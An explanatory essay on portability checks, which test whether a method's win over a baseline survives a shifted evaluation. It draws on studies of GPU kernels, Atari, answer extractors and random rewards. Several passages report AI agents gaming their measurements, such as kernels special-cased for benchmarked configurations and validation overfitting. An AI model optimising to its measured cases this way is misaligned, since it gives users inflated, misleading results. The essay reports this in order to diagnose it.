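# Portability checks: testing whether a method that wins on one toy evaluation still wins on a shifted variant

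## What a portability check asks

A portability check is a small experiment that tests whether a machine-learning method that beats a baseline on one evaluation still beats it on a slightly different one. The method might be a training recipe, a prompt, or the program around an AI agent. The researcher changes the evaluation a little and runs both the method and the baseline again. If the method no longer wins, its first win probably depended partly on something specific to the original evaluation, and it would be unwise to run a larger experiment before finding out what.

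Suppose that the baseline scores 60 out of 100 on the original evaluation and the method 70. The researcher then builds two changed versions, one with harder problems and one with similar problems in a different format. The numbers are invented:

| Evaluation | Baseline | Method | Method minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Harder problems | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Different format | 58 | 58 | 0 |

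To choose between the method and the baseline, we need to know whether the method's advantage persists, and its score alone can't show that. On the harder problems, the method's score falls by 15 points, but the baseline's score also falls, and the method still leads by ten points. In the new format, the method's score falls by 12 points while the baseline's hardly changes, which leaves the method with no advantage. Someone who looked only at the method's score would wrongly conclude that the method held up better in the new format.

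A method's lead on one test sometimes carries over to another and sometimes does not. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure, and then re-ran a decade's worth of image classifiers on it. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3 to 67.0 percent accuracy and a version of VGG-19 fell from 74.2 to 61.9, but ResNet's lead grew from 4.1 points to 5.1. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe the opposite outcome in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of evaluation failures. Pre-training on ImageNet helps a model read chest X-rays, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy are not likely to read them better.

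Call everything that fixes an evaluation the *setup*: task data, model, scorer, prompts, settings and budget. A *shifted variant* is a copy of the setup with one or a few of these properties deliberately changed. The *gain* is the method's score minus the baseline's score on one setup. A *portability check*, then, is a small run of method and baseline on a shifted variant, to see whether the gain persists. Write P for the distribution of tasks and conditions behind the original setup and Q for the distribution behind the shifted variant, and let M and B be the expected scores of method and baseline. Then

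G(P) = M(P) − B(P) and G(Q) = M(Q) − B(Q).

The original experiment estimated G(P). The check estimates G(Q). Subtracting one from the other gives

G(Q) − G(P) = [M(Q) − M(P)] − [B(Q) − B(P)],

so the gain changes by whatever happened to the method less whatever happened to the baseline. For the harder problems that is −15 − (−15) = 0, and for the new format −12 − (−2) = −10. A researcher who re-runs only the method has the first bracket and no way of getting to the answer.

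The same quantity goes by other names. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a causal effect: the expected outcome of a training recipe with a change, minus the expected outcome without it. In that paper, "external validity" concerns the gap between the effect under one recipe and the effect under another. Liao and colleagues use "algorithm transfer" for the correlation between an algorithm's advantage over its baselines on one problem and its advantage on another. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-modifying AI systems, recommends that studies report a system's gain over its unimproved version alongside its plain score.

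*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows that practice. It compares successive versions of AIDE, an agent that optimises code against a metric, with the starting version, under the same constraints and on benchmarks not used to select the later versions. Some of the largest gains came in weather forecasting, which was far from anything in the selection tasks, though that benchmark consisted of one task and three seeds. *JANUS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap between scores in original and shifted settings, which looks more like the wrong question. Its research agent, tested on three tasks, had the highest final scores in both settings and the smallest gap between them. A small gap alone would not show whether the advantage held. But a gap smaller than the rivals' means, by the equation above, that the lead did not shrink, provided the two settings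 share a scale.

### Seeds, fresh samples and full validation

Three other tests resemble a portability check closely enough that people report them as one.

Rerunning a comparison with new random seeds changes only the initial weights, the order of the data, and the random choices in a model's output. Because the tasks stay fixed, the spread between runs is the cleanest way to tell whether the win was a single lucky run. New seeds cannot show whether the win depends on something all the runs share. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained language models to act as machine-learning agents and compared them with the untrained versions on a benchmark called MLGym, using three evaluation seeds and the same task environments. The trained agents might only have become familiar with MLGym's interaction format, and more seeds would not have revealed this because every run uses that format. The researchers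 therefore tested the agents elsewhere too, including on a workflow with a different structure, in which the agent receives the training script of a small language model and must find settings that beat a baseline. The gains there suggest that familiarity with the interface is, in the paper's words, "not the sole explanation".

A fresh sample consists of new items from the same source, collected in the same way, with everything else as it was. It can expose a method that fits the particular items on which its developers chose it. Seeds miss this, since the items stay put. Recht and colleagues split the loss of accuracy between an old test set and a new one into three parts, and because a gain is a difference of two scores, the same split works for gains. With S for the old items and S′ for the new:

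G(S) − G(S′) = [G(S) − G(P)] + [G(P) − G(Q)] + [G(Q) − G(S′)].

The first bracket combines the inflation from developing the method on S with the luck of which items S contains. The middle bracket is the effect of the shift, and the last is sampling error in the new items. In a true fresh sample, Q equals P, so the middle bracket is zero, and a drop too large for sampling error suggests that the old items overstated the method's performance. In a shifted variant with new items, all three brackets can contribute to the drop. Isolating the effect of the shift therefore also requires a fresh sample, or at least an old one that nobody tuned on.

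Fresh samples are harder to collect than the definition suggests. Recht and colleagues tried to collect one by using the same image sources and following the original labelling instructions, but every model did worse on the new images. With 10,000 images, the 95 percent confidence interval is about one point either way, so chance could not account for a drop of eleven points. The later models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set, yet they lost less than the earlier ones, which is evidence against overfitting to it. Recht and colleagues settled on the explanation that the new images were slightly harder, which means they had unintentionally built a shifted variant.

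*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in its use of the word "portability". There the term refers to comparisons across "different presentations of the same decision", not across fresh draws of the same variables. Everything that affects the payoff stays fixed, and only the framing varies. That is stricter than the notion used here, which also allows changes in substance, such as harder problems or a bigger model.

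Full validation means running the method in its intended use, at full size and on the real workload. Some failures appear only there. König and colleagues give the example of emergent behaviours, abilities that models show only above some size, which experiments below that size cannot study. They also insist that small models alone can never establish whether their results predict those of large models, so somebody has to run the larger experiment. A portability check does not replace full validation, since Q is normally a variant of P that takes little compute to run, and the intended use differs from both. But besides needing less compute, the check can make a failure easier to diagnose. If a single property changed and the gain disappeared, that property is a possible cause. In the intended use, the data, the model and the budget have all changed at once, so a failure alone doesn't show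 which change caused it.

### Why work on toy setups at all

The first win comes from a *toy setup*, a small setup that takes little compute and stands in for a harder or larger problem. The simplest argument for using one is that it allows many runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) work with language models that start at 4 million parameters and train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. They wanted to recover a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data. With 4 combinations of training settings per model size, they could not see a law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. König and colleagues remark that developers at the frontier can train a model only once.

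Ruml (2010), in *The Logic of Benchmarking*, argued for using small problems in heuristic search, the field of algorithms that find routes and solve puzzles. He had met reviewers who demanded test problems that take some minimum time to solve, anywhere from a few seconds to many minutes, and had seen a good paper rejected partly because its problems ran in milliseconds. He replied that other people can re-run small problems, and that small problems leave time to test more varied ones. Variety is needed because incidental details can affect running time. Ruml cites a study in which the size of a text variable in the operating system and the order in which the programmer listed files changed a program's running time by almost 10 percent in either direction, even though the source code stayed the same. The remedy is to test on many different problems and isolate the cause of any speed-up, both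 of which take many runs.

*Which research results will generalize?* (Grosse, 2014), a post on a Princeton research group's site, emphasizes controlling one factor at a time. Grosse recalls an object-detection project in which he and a colleague swapped one software package for another that solved the same mathematical problem, and performance collapsed. The colleague spent a week tracing the collapse to the packages' different stopping rules. A researcher can track down such a cause on a small dataset, but on a large one, where each run lasts days, the comparison may well be published with the discrepancy unexplained.

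Ruml shares the worry that a toy setup rewards what matters only there. A trick that works only on a toy problem interests few people, because hardly anyone faces that problem. He quotes a journal reviewer who feared a field absorbed in the peculiarities of the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game. He also mentions an experiment on search trees in which theory and small runs agreed, but much larger runs showed the reverse. He defends small experiments by arguing that even a large run could be contradicted at a still larger size, so every extrapolation is speculative. This is logically correct, but it doesn't much help a researcher with a definite target, who can run the method at the target size and avoid extrapolating in size.

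How much toy results mislead seems to depend on details of the toy. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to compare how small and large models rank different recipes for training data. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, low enough to lead to the wrong choice of recipe. It rose above 0.92 when the small models were trained with a much lower learning rate. The small runs alone could not have shown which learning rate gave the more reliable ranking.

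Grosse goes further than Ruml. He thinks a finding like "algorithm A works better than algorithm B" probably won't generalise, but knowledge of tradeoffs will, such as that a certain technique reduces overfitting and makes the training signal noisier. He therefore defends toy problems as places to find out why something works. A search loop (a process, human or automated, that proposes methods, scores them and keeps the best) produces an A-beats-B result, often without an explanation. The good arguments for toy setups don't apply to such a win until somebody tests it in varied settings. Papers often include little such variation. In a sample of 103 papers from 2016 to 2021, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65 percent used three datasets or fewer. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that try to invent better machine-learning methods, requires this variation by scoring every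 solution in several settings, at scales chosen to test whether the method stays effective when scaled up.

### When to run one

A portability check works like a *smoke test* for the claim that a method works in general. It is a quick test that can expose a gross failure but cannot certify success. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Smoke Testing* trace the software term to hardware, where technicians switched on a repaired component and passed it if no smoke came out. According to McConnell (1996), in *Daily Build and Smoke Test*, a smoke test should run the whole system from end to end and be able to expose major problems, but it need not be exhaustive. A program that passes is stable enough for more thorough testing.

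The check comes after a win, because without a gain on P there is nothing to carry over, and before a costly run. Microsoft similarly advises running a short, light test before any long, heavy one. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent experiment for two days on the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training time. Karpathy then applied them to a larger model and got an 11 percent speed-up. This was a portability check with model size as the shifted property. It was far from full validation, because the larger model was still fairly small.

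A portability check is also useful before making a general claim about a method, whether in a paper or to colleagues who will use it on something else. A researcher who means to use the method only on the original setup can skip the check. Such cases are less rare than they sound. Ruml, for example, had worked on an industrial application in which the program had 270 milliseconds for each problem, so the small problem was the real one. If the intended use is as easy to test as a shifted variant, it makes more sense to test the intended use.

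## Why a winning method can depend on its setup

A method can beat its baseline on a toy setup but not elsewhere for several reasons. The win may have been luck. The developer may have tuned the method to the particular cases in the evaluation. The method may exploit a property of the setup that nobody noticed, or it may need an ability that the model in the setup has and other models lack. Several of these can contribute to a single failure, but each shows up under a different change to the setup.

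### Luck in selection

Every score from a finite test contains some noise. A researcher who tries many candidates and keeps the top scorer will tend to pick one whose noise was favourable, so the winner's score is too high on average, even when all the candidates are equally good. This extra gain comes from chance rather than from the method or the setup, and it tends to shrink when someone retests the winner.

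*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI research agents, describes an agent that was choosing data to fine-tune a language model. The agent was trying to raise the model's score on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts that checks whether a model follows instructions. The original model scored 0.473 on the full test. The agent then scored fine-tuned versions on only 50 prompts and got a result of 0.52. The standard error was 0.07, so the lead of about 0.05 could easily have been noise. When the agent switched to all 541 prompts, no fine-tuned version beat the original.

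In a long search, luck can also send the search in the wrong direction. Earlier research agents, which write and run machine-learning code for hours, did best early and then got worse, and their developers blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIRA2* that the cause was noise. The agents had split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a mediocre solution could survive on a lucky split. When the researchers fixed the splits, hid the labels and scored solutions outside the agent, the agent's average percentile rank against human competitors rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. Without these measures it stayed at about 57. Choosing the final solution on data the search had used worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen data, which is good evidence against memorisation. The evidence that luck was the cause is weaker, because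 the new protocol also kept out scores inflated by bugs in the agents' own evaluation code, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

A gain that came from chance would also vanish on a shifted variant, and the researcher might then blame the shift. It makes sense to rerun the original comparison with new seeds or a fresh sample before testing the variant.

### Tuning to the measured cases

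A search loop gets feedback only on the cases it measures. It keeps changes that help on those cases, regardless of their effect on others. Unlike a gain due to chance, the resulting gain is real, at least on those cases.

In ordinary machine-learning research, winning methods seem to depend on their setup less than one might expect. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let AI agents develop models on eight datasets, guided by scores on a validation set, and then tested how much the agents' strategies depended on that set. They compressed each strategy into a prompt of a few dozen tokens (word fragments) and gave it to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The fresh agents largely matched the originals. A prompt that short can't carry much information about thousands of validation examples, which suggests that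 the strategies were mostly general. Agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on *held-out* data, which nobody used, saw or scored during development.

The validation sets in that study came from the same source as the held-out data, and most had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. A search leaves much more room for tuning when it measures only three cases and its programs can detect which case they are running.

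### The GPU-kernel study

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three frontier language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that a graphics processor runs many times in parallel. There were 22 tasks: ten scientific computations, such as simulating fluids or gravity, and twelve cryptographic ones.

For each pairing of task and model, the search started from a simple working program. In each round, the model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed timings, and proposed a new version. The loop ran this version on the measured configurations, usually three, and scored its speed as a fraction of the hardware's limit, averaged over those configurations. Any wrong output made the score zero. The loop kept the new version only if it beat the best score so far. Most searches lasted ten to fifteen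 rounds. Gallego then ran the surviving program on one configuration held out from the search, which had a new problem size, a different set of cryptographic parameters, or data with a different distribution. No prompt suggested cheating, and the cryptographic task descriptions required programs to work for any parameters they received.

In 53 of the 65 completed searches, the final program was at least 5 percent faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. Of those 53 wins, 37 carried over to the held-out configuration by the same standard, though four of these 37 programs contained a branch written for a held-out configuration that the task description had revealed. The other 16 wins (30 percent) did not carry over. Gallego traced each failure to a cause: nine programs favoured particular configurations, two produced wrong results, three relied on statistical features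 of the measured cases, and two had reached a hardware limit. The table gives examples. Speeds are multiples of the starting program's speed on the same configuration, so 1 means no gain.

| Task | Model | What the winning program did | Measured | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | Opus 4.7 | Tuned one branch and neglected the other | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | Had fast code for three sizes only | 2.95 | 0.23 |
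| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | Used a subroutine that is slow when repeated often | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| Lookup argument | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Had a wrong constant on a path that never ran | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Monte Carlo sampler | Opus 4.7 | Treated 24 dimensions as 32 | 10.6 | Wrong output |
| Bucket sums | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Assumed evenly spread data | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Number-theoretic transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ran into the memory's speed limit | 1.40 | 1.01 |

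Sumcheck is a step in a cryptographic proof that combines several tables of numbers. The number of tables, d, reaches the program as a parameter. Every measured configuration had d = 2, and in the fourth round Opus added a branch that amounts to this:

```
if d == 2:  hand-written formula, three multiplications per pair
else:       general loop for any d
```

The winning program's accompanying note called d = 2 "the benchmark case". The held-out configuration had d = 3, so it ran the general loop, which the search had never been rewarded for improving. This is *fingerprinting*, in which a method behaves differently depending on which test configuration it detects. The program complied with the task description's ban on fixing such values in advance, because it read d while running and only then branched on it.

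The Fourier-transform program does the same thing, but its fallback is worse. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), an earlier paper on the scientific tasks, includes the program's code, which has hand-written routines for lines of 32, 64 and 128 points. For any other length N, the program uses a textbook method whose work grows with N² instead of N log N. At the held-out length of 256, each output takes about 32 times as much arithmetic as in the starting program.

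Good programmers often write special cases, and there is nothing inherently wrong with them. For a hash function called Poseidon2, Opus wrote a branch for every size listed in the task description and tuned them all equally. That program was still faster than the starting program on the held-out size, though only by 6 percent. Special cases become a problem when a programmer tunes the measured branch and neglects the rest, and a search that times only the measured branch favors programs like this.

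Two programs failed on code the search had never checked. In the lookup task, Gemini wrote a code path for a second number system and got a constant wrong by five in roughly nine billion. None of the measured configurations used that path, so every correctness check passed. GPT-5.5 wrote the same path with the right constant, and its program ran 27 times as fast as the starting program on the held-out configuration. In the Monte Carlo sampler, Opus wrote versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent everything else to the version for 32. With 24 dimensions, the program returned samples from the wrong distribution.

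The carry-less multiplication program has no branch on the configuration. Opus rewrote a shared subroutine so that it looks up partial results in a small table. In the measured configurations, each thread of the program contains three copies of this subroutine, and the program runs at about twice its original speed. The held-out configuration needs 15 copies, so the tables no longer fit in the processor's registers, its fastest memory. The program's output is still correct, but its speed drops to about a third of the original. Gallego argues that reading the code would not reveal the slowdown, because it comes from how many copies the processor has to hold at once. The model never mentioned the held-out configuration in ten rounds of recorded reasoning, and running the program there exposed the problem.

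In the bucket task, the program adds points on a curve into numbered buckets. The measured data spread the points evenly, but the held-out data followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few values are very common, and a single bucket received about 38 percent of the traffic. Gemini's program gave each bucket one worker, which was efficient while each worker had about one point to handle but slow once a single worker had most of the queue. Opus's program used a shared list sized for even traffic, and its speed-up fell from 8.36 to 1.18. That still counted among the 37 transfers because the program remained more than 5 percent faster than the starting one, so the 30 percent leaves out wins that shrank drastically but did not disappear.

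An average can hide this sort of specialisation even among the measured cases. On the Ising model, a simulation of a magnet on a grid, one of Opus's programs was slower than the starting program on both of the larger measured grids. It was kept because its gain on the smallest grid outweighed those losses in the average. On the held-out grid, which was also large, it ran at 0.94 times the starting program's speed.

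The number-theoretic transform failed at the held-out size because memory was already delivering data as fast as it could for both the starting program and the winner. The baseline had no *headroom* (the gap between its score and the best possible score), so even a real improvement could not have shown up.

The headline rate of 30 percent calls for some caution. Gallego ran one search per pairing of task and model, all on one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and presents the study as evidence that these mechanisms exist, not as a ranking of models. The 95 percent interval would run from about 20 to 44 percent if the 53 wins were independent, but they are not, because as many as three share a task. Most failures were also mild. Twelve of the 16 programs ended between 0.88 and 1.02 times the starting speed, so they lost the gain but did little further damage. The classification is also somewhat uncertain.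 A language model assigned the grades, and a second model that could not see them gave the same grade in 15 of 21 cases.

Gallego also repeated three of the searches, all with Opus. The search on a chain of hash computations again produced a win that carried over. On carry-less multiplication, none of the ten new candidates beat the starting program, so there was no win to test. On sumcheck, the new winner contained no branch on d, yet it reached only 0.89 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration, almost the same as before. This time Opus had sped up multiplication only in the number system that the measured configurations used, which the held-out configuration did not use. Three repeats are few, but the sumcheck result suggests that the weakness came from what the search measured rather than from one unlucky program.

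The kernel study is compatible with Bertran and colleagues' finding. A short description shows that a strategy hasn't memorised thousands of examples, but a strategy as short as "make d = 2 fast" can still be tuned to one setting, and tests on new inputs with d = 2 would have confirmed its full gain. A new case can expose this kind of tuning only if it differs in something the search could have tuned to. The check also has to measure the gain itself, because eight of the nine programs that favoured particular configurations gave correct output on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the starting program.

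### An unnoticed property of the setup

A method sometimes wins by relying on a regularity that every case in the evaluation shares but that the designers never meant to test. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because they have the regularity too.

An older example comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets AI agents play dozens of Atari games to test whether they can learn to act well in varied situations. The original console had no source of randomness, so nearly every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner called the Brute that exploits this. It records the sequences of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally deviates at random to look for a better one. On the game Asterix,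 the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen. In an earlier evaluation with a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*. At every step there is a 25 percent chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. They designed the change so that it would not make the games harder for agents that don't rely on determinism. They ran the methods again:

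| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix, the Brute went from leading DQN by 3,408 points to trailing it by 2,815. DQN's score hardly changed, so almost all of the change came from a drop in the Brute's score, as we would expect if its lead had depended on determinism.

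A variant exposes a method's dependence on a property of its setup only if it changes that property. Some other ways of adding randomness would not have exposed the Brute's dependence on predictable games. Researchers had already tried starting each game from a randomly chosen position or after a random number of idle steps. But the game is as predictable as before from then on, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well.

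A deterministic test can also give the wrong ranking of two versions of the same method. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015) that compared two versions of a game-playing program. One memorised action sequences, and the other was trained with random disturbances. The memorising version scored higher in the deterministic games but lower under several mild forms of randomness.

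Machado and colleagues built sticky actions into a new version of the environment and recommended them as the standard for training and testing. Two years later, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them in all its experiments, at the same 25 percent rate. Recent work on search loops adds a different safeguard by preventing the search from using the final test. Gallego holds out configurations, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues hide data splits.

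The unnoticed property can also be in the scorer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Researchers often report that the trained model also improves on unrelated multiple-choice tests. To score these tests, a program called an answer extractor must find the chosen answer in the model's text. Some extractors search only inside a LaTeX box, which mathematicians use to mark a final result.

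Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a model before and after such training, and scored the same outputs in two ways. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points with an extractor that accepted an answer in the box or in plain text. The remaining 82 percent of the gain came from where the models wrote their answers. The original models had usually stated an answer too, but in a phrase such as "the answer is B", and the training had taught them to use the box. On free-form mathematics problems, both models boxed nearly every answer and the extractors that read only the box showed almost no such effect, so testing only on those problems would not have revealed the problem.

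Lyu wrote the second extractor, which might have biased the result, but a check with independent language-model readers gave a figure of 77 percent. Format explained almost none of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair from another training recipe, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. These gains are also not the ones the models' developers published, since Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests where the developers' own code doesn't use them. Still, this check takes less compute than most portability checks, because the researcher replaces the scorer and re-reads stored outputs without training or running any model.

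### An ability that other models lack

Many methods work by drawing on an ability the model already has. Asking a model to check its arithmetic by writing code, for example, helps only if it can write code. The gain disappears on a model without that ability, even if the first measurement was sound.

Training with random rewards can raise a model's score in one setup and fail to in another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. On Llama and OLMo2 models, random rewards helped little or did harm, and even the Qwen gain largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 contest. A researcher who tested a new reward scheme only on Qwen and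 MATH-500 could therefore see a large gain that had almost nothing to do with the scheme.

Researchers disagree about what the Qwen model has that the others lack. One explanation is that it already tends to reason in code, and that the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update strengthens this habit whatever the rewards are. Another is that it has memorized test problems, so the training may mostly help it retrieve answers it has already seen. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, against 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers think the model's strength matters more, and also report gains outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

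*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which argues that the test data was contaminated, also reports that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, substantially lowered the untrained Qwen model's scores. The model's starting accuracy therefore probably understated its ability, and some of the gain from random rewards might be a format effect like the one Lyu measured. If so, the unnoticed property and the special ability both contributed.

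*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) comes closest to isolating the model's effect. In one experiment, two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2 learned from identical responses with identical random rewards, and the outcomes still differed, so the difference had to come from the checkpoints.

Running the method and the baseline on a model from another family would expose this kind of dependence. If the apparent ability is really memorization, a test published after the model's training would also expose it. A second model from the same family is a weaker choice. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen3-8B also gained substantially from training with incorrect rewards, while the Llama and OLMo models did not.

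## Choosing what to change and by how much

A shifted variant could change almost anything in the setup, so it makes sense to start from the claim the researcher wants to make about the method. The researcher can then list the properties of the setup that the gain might depend on and pick one that should not matter if the claim is true. The variant changes that property but has to keep the *mechanism under test*, meaning the problem the method addresses and the reason it should help.

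### From the claim to the variant

In the kernel study, Opus tuned a sumcheck program for two tables of numbers. The claim might be that this program computes sumcheck faster than the starting program. The speedup could depend on the number of tables, their length, the number system or the chip. The task description required programs to work for any number of tables, so the claim covers three tables, and losing the speedup there counts against it. If the claim were only that the program is faster with two tables, a run with three would not test it. It helps to write the claim down before the run, because after a failure one can always find a narrower claim that fits the results.

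When the list is long, the best properties to change are those that had the same value in every case the search measured but will have other values in the intended use. The number of tables is one example.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot-control models, writes the shifted distribution as φ(D; η), where D is the original distribution, φ is a transformation and η is its parameter. The task's objective and success criterion stay the same. In this notation, φ determines what changes and η determines by how much.

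Researchers can easily change the mechanism by accident. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes a study in which AI agents invented training methods to stop language models from behaving badly in ten ways, such as lying. The paper notes that a model may lie because a conversation puts it under pressure or because someone has told it to lie. A method that fixes the first problem may not fix the second. If a researcher develops a method on lies told under pressure and tests it on lies the model was told to tell, a failure shows only that the method doesn't solve a different problem.

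Training settings raise a similar difficulty, because some of them belong to the method. *MLS-Bench* restricts the settings that all methods share, such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data, to fixed ranges. It leaves open the settings that define a method, such as the learning-rate schedule in a task about optimisers. A portability check can make the same distinction by changing the batch size to test an optimiser under new conditions while keeping its schedule fixed, since a new schedule would make it a different optimiser.

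A researcher can also remove the mechanism and see whether the gain disappears. If it persists, something else produced it. The random-reward experiments described earlier worked this way, and most of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in artificial worlds, pairs such a control with an ordinary variant. One agent investigates a first world and submits a program. A second agent receives this program and investigates two more worlds, one that shares the first world's mechanism and one that does not. A fresh agent investigates the same two worlds without the program. Across 35 studies with nine models, agents with the program solved the related world six times and fresh agents solved it four times. Agents with the program never solved the control world, and fresh agents solved it once. The program's advantage appears only in the related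 world, as it should, but with so few solutions it could easily be chance.

### Properties to change

The table gives an example for each of eight properties. Some are from studies that the previous sections described.

| Property | Original setup | Shifted variant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Some text-adventure games from a benchmark of power seeking | Other games from the same benchmark | Chen and colleagues |
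| Domain | Answers and claims about a source document | Judging whether a summary fits its source | Chen and colleagues |
| Task format | Hostile instructions hidden in text | Hostile instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools | Chen and colleagues |
| Problem size | 128 sequences of 512 tokens | 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens | Liu and colleagues |
| Data statistics | Points spread evenly over buckets | Many points in a few buckets | Gallego |
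| Scorer | Reads only boxed answers | Also reads answers in plain text | Lyu |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama and OLMo2 models | *Checking the Checkers* |
| Training settings | Standard learning rate | Much lower learning rate | *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* |

Even a minimal change of scenario can shift scores considerably. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) uses a short puzzle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always M + 1. Changing N and M doesn't alter the puzzle's structure or difficulty, yet the accuracy of most models tested fluctuated strongly between versions. Control problems of similar form ruled out trouble reading the sentences or numbers as the cause. In an earlier version of the work, *Alice in Wonderland*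 (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the better performers, solved some versions more than 30 percent of the time and did far worse on others. These models are old, and the experiments measured scores rather than a method's gain over a baseline. But the results suggest that a check with a single new version of a problem could favour the method or the baseline by accident, so it is better to average over several versions.

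Changing the problem size often changes other things too. Liu and colleagues created the kernel variant in the table to test whether a faster program for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, would stay faster on a different workload. They halved the number of sequences and doubled their length, so both workloads contain 65,536 tokens. Attention compares every token with every other token in its sequence, so the number of comparisons per attention head still doubles, from about 34 million to about 67 million. The variant therefore keeps the amount of input constant but changes how much of the work is attention. The baseline program took 32.6 milliseconds on the original workload and 45.9 milliseconds on the new one.

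The direction of a size change matters too. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained models on puzzles in which a rule transforms a grid. Some training runs used grids of up to 15 by 15 cells and others used grids larger than 16 by 16, with the same family of rules. One model scored 44.2 points lower on large grids after training on small ones, but only 13.6 points lower on small grids after training on large ones. Another model lost 58.5 points going from small to large. The researchers attribute the drop partly to length, since a larger grid becomes a longer text. These are also differences in score, and a baseline might have lost just as much. Still, a toy setup is usually smaller than the problem it stands in for, so a variant that makes the problem larger is likely to be more informative.

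A researcher can check whether a resized problem still measures the same thing by running two or three methods whose order is well established and seeing whether they keep that order. *MLS-Bench* uses a similar test, requiring every setting to reproduce the published ranking of existing baselines. The test is useful but not conclusive, because a new kind of method may respond to size differently from all the old ones.

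When the variant changes the training data, the method has to train again on the new data. Liu and colleagues moved a small language model from ClimbMix, its original corpus, to TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They froze each training method and retrained the model from scratch with the same tokenizer, sequence length and 1,200 seconds of training. In a third task, predicting maize traits from genes and weather, they retrained the methods on a new group of hybrids. Testing the already trained models on new data would have shown whether the models transfer, not whether the methods do.

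A new scorer has to measure the same behaviour as the old one. To save time, Chen and colleagues sometimes replaced a benchmark's specially trained judge with a stronger general-purpose model, and they checked that it reproduced the original grades. Without such a check, a method's gain might disappear only because the new scorer is worse.

### Near and far variants

Whether a variant is near or far depends on what the search has already covered. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* classifies three of its held-out benchmarks as near variants because they contain new tasks from families that also appeared in the selection tasks, and classifies weather forecasting as a far one.

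*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes tests for AI systems that learn from earlier research problems, describes each distance between problems by what stays the same. A test within a domain changes the research problem but keeps the field. A cross-task test changes the structure of the task but keeps an operation, such as working out a hidden variable. A cross-domain test changes the field but keeps the problem's underlying structure. The paper also proposes tasks on which old strategies should not help, to test whether a system has learned when to use them.

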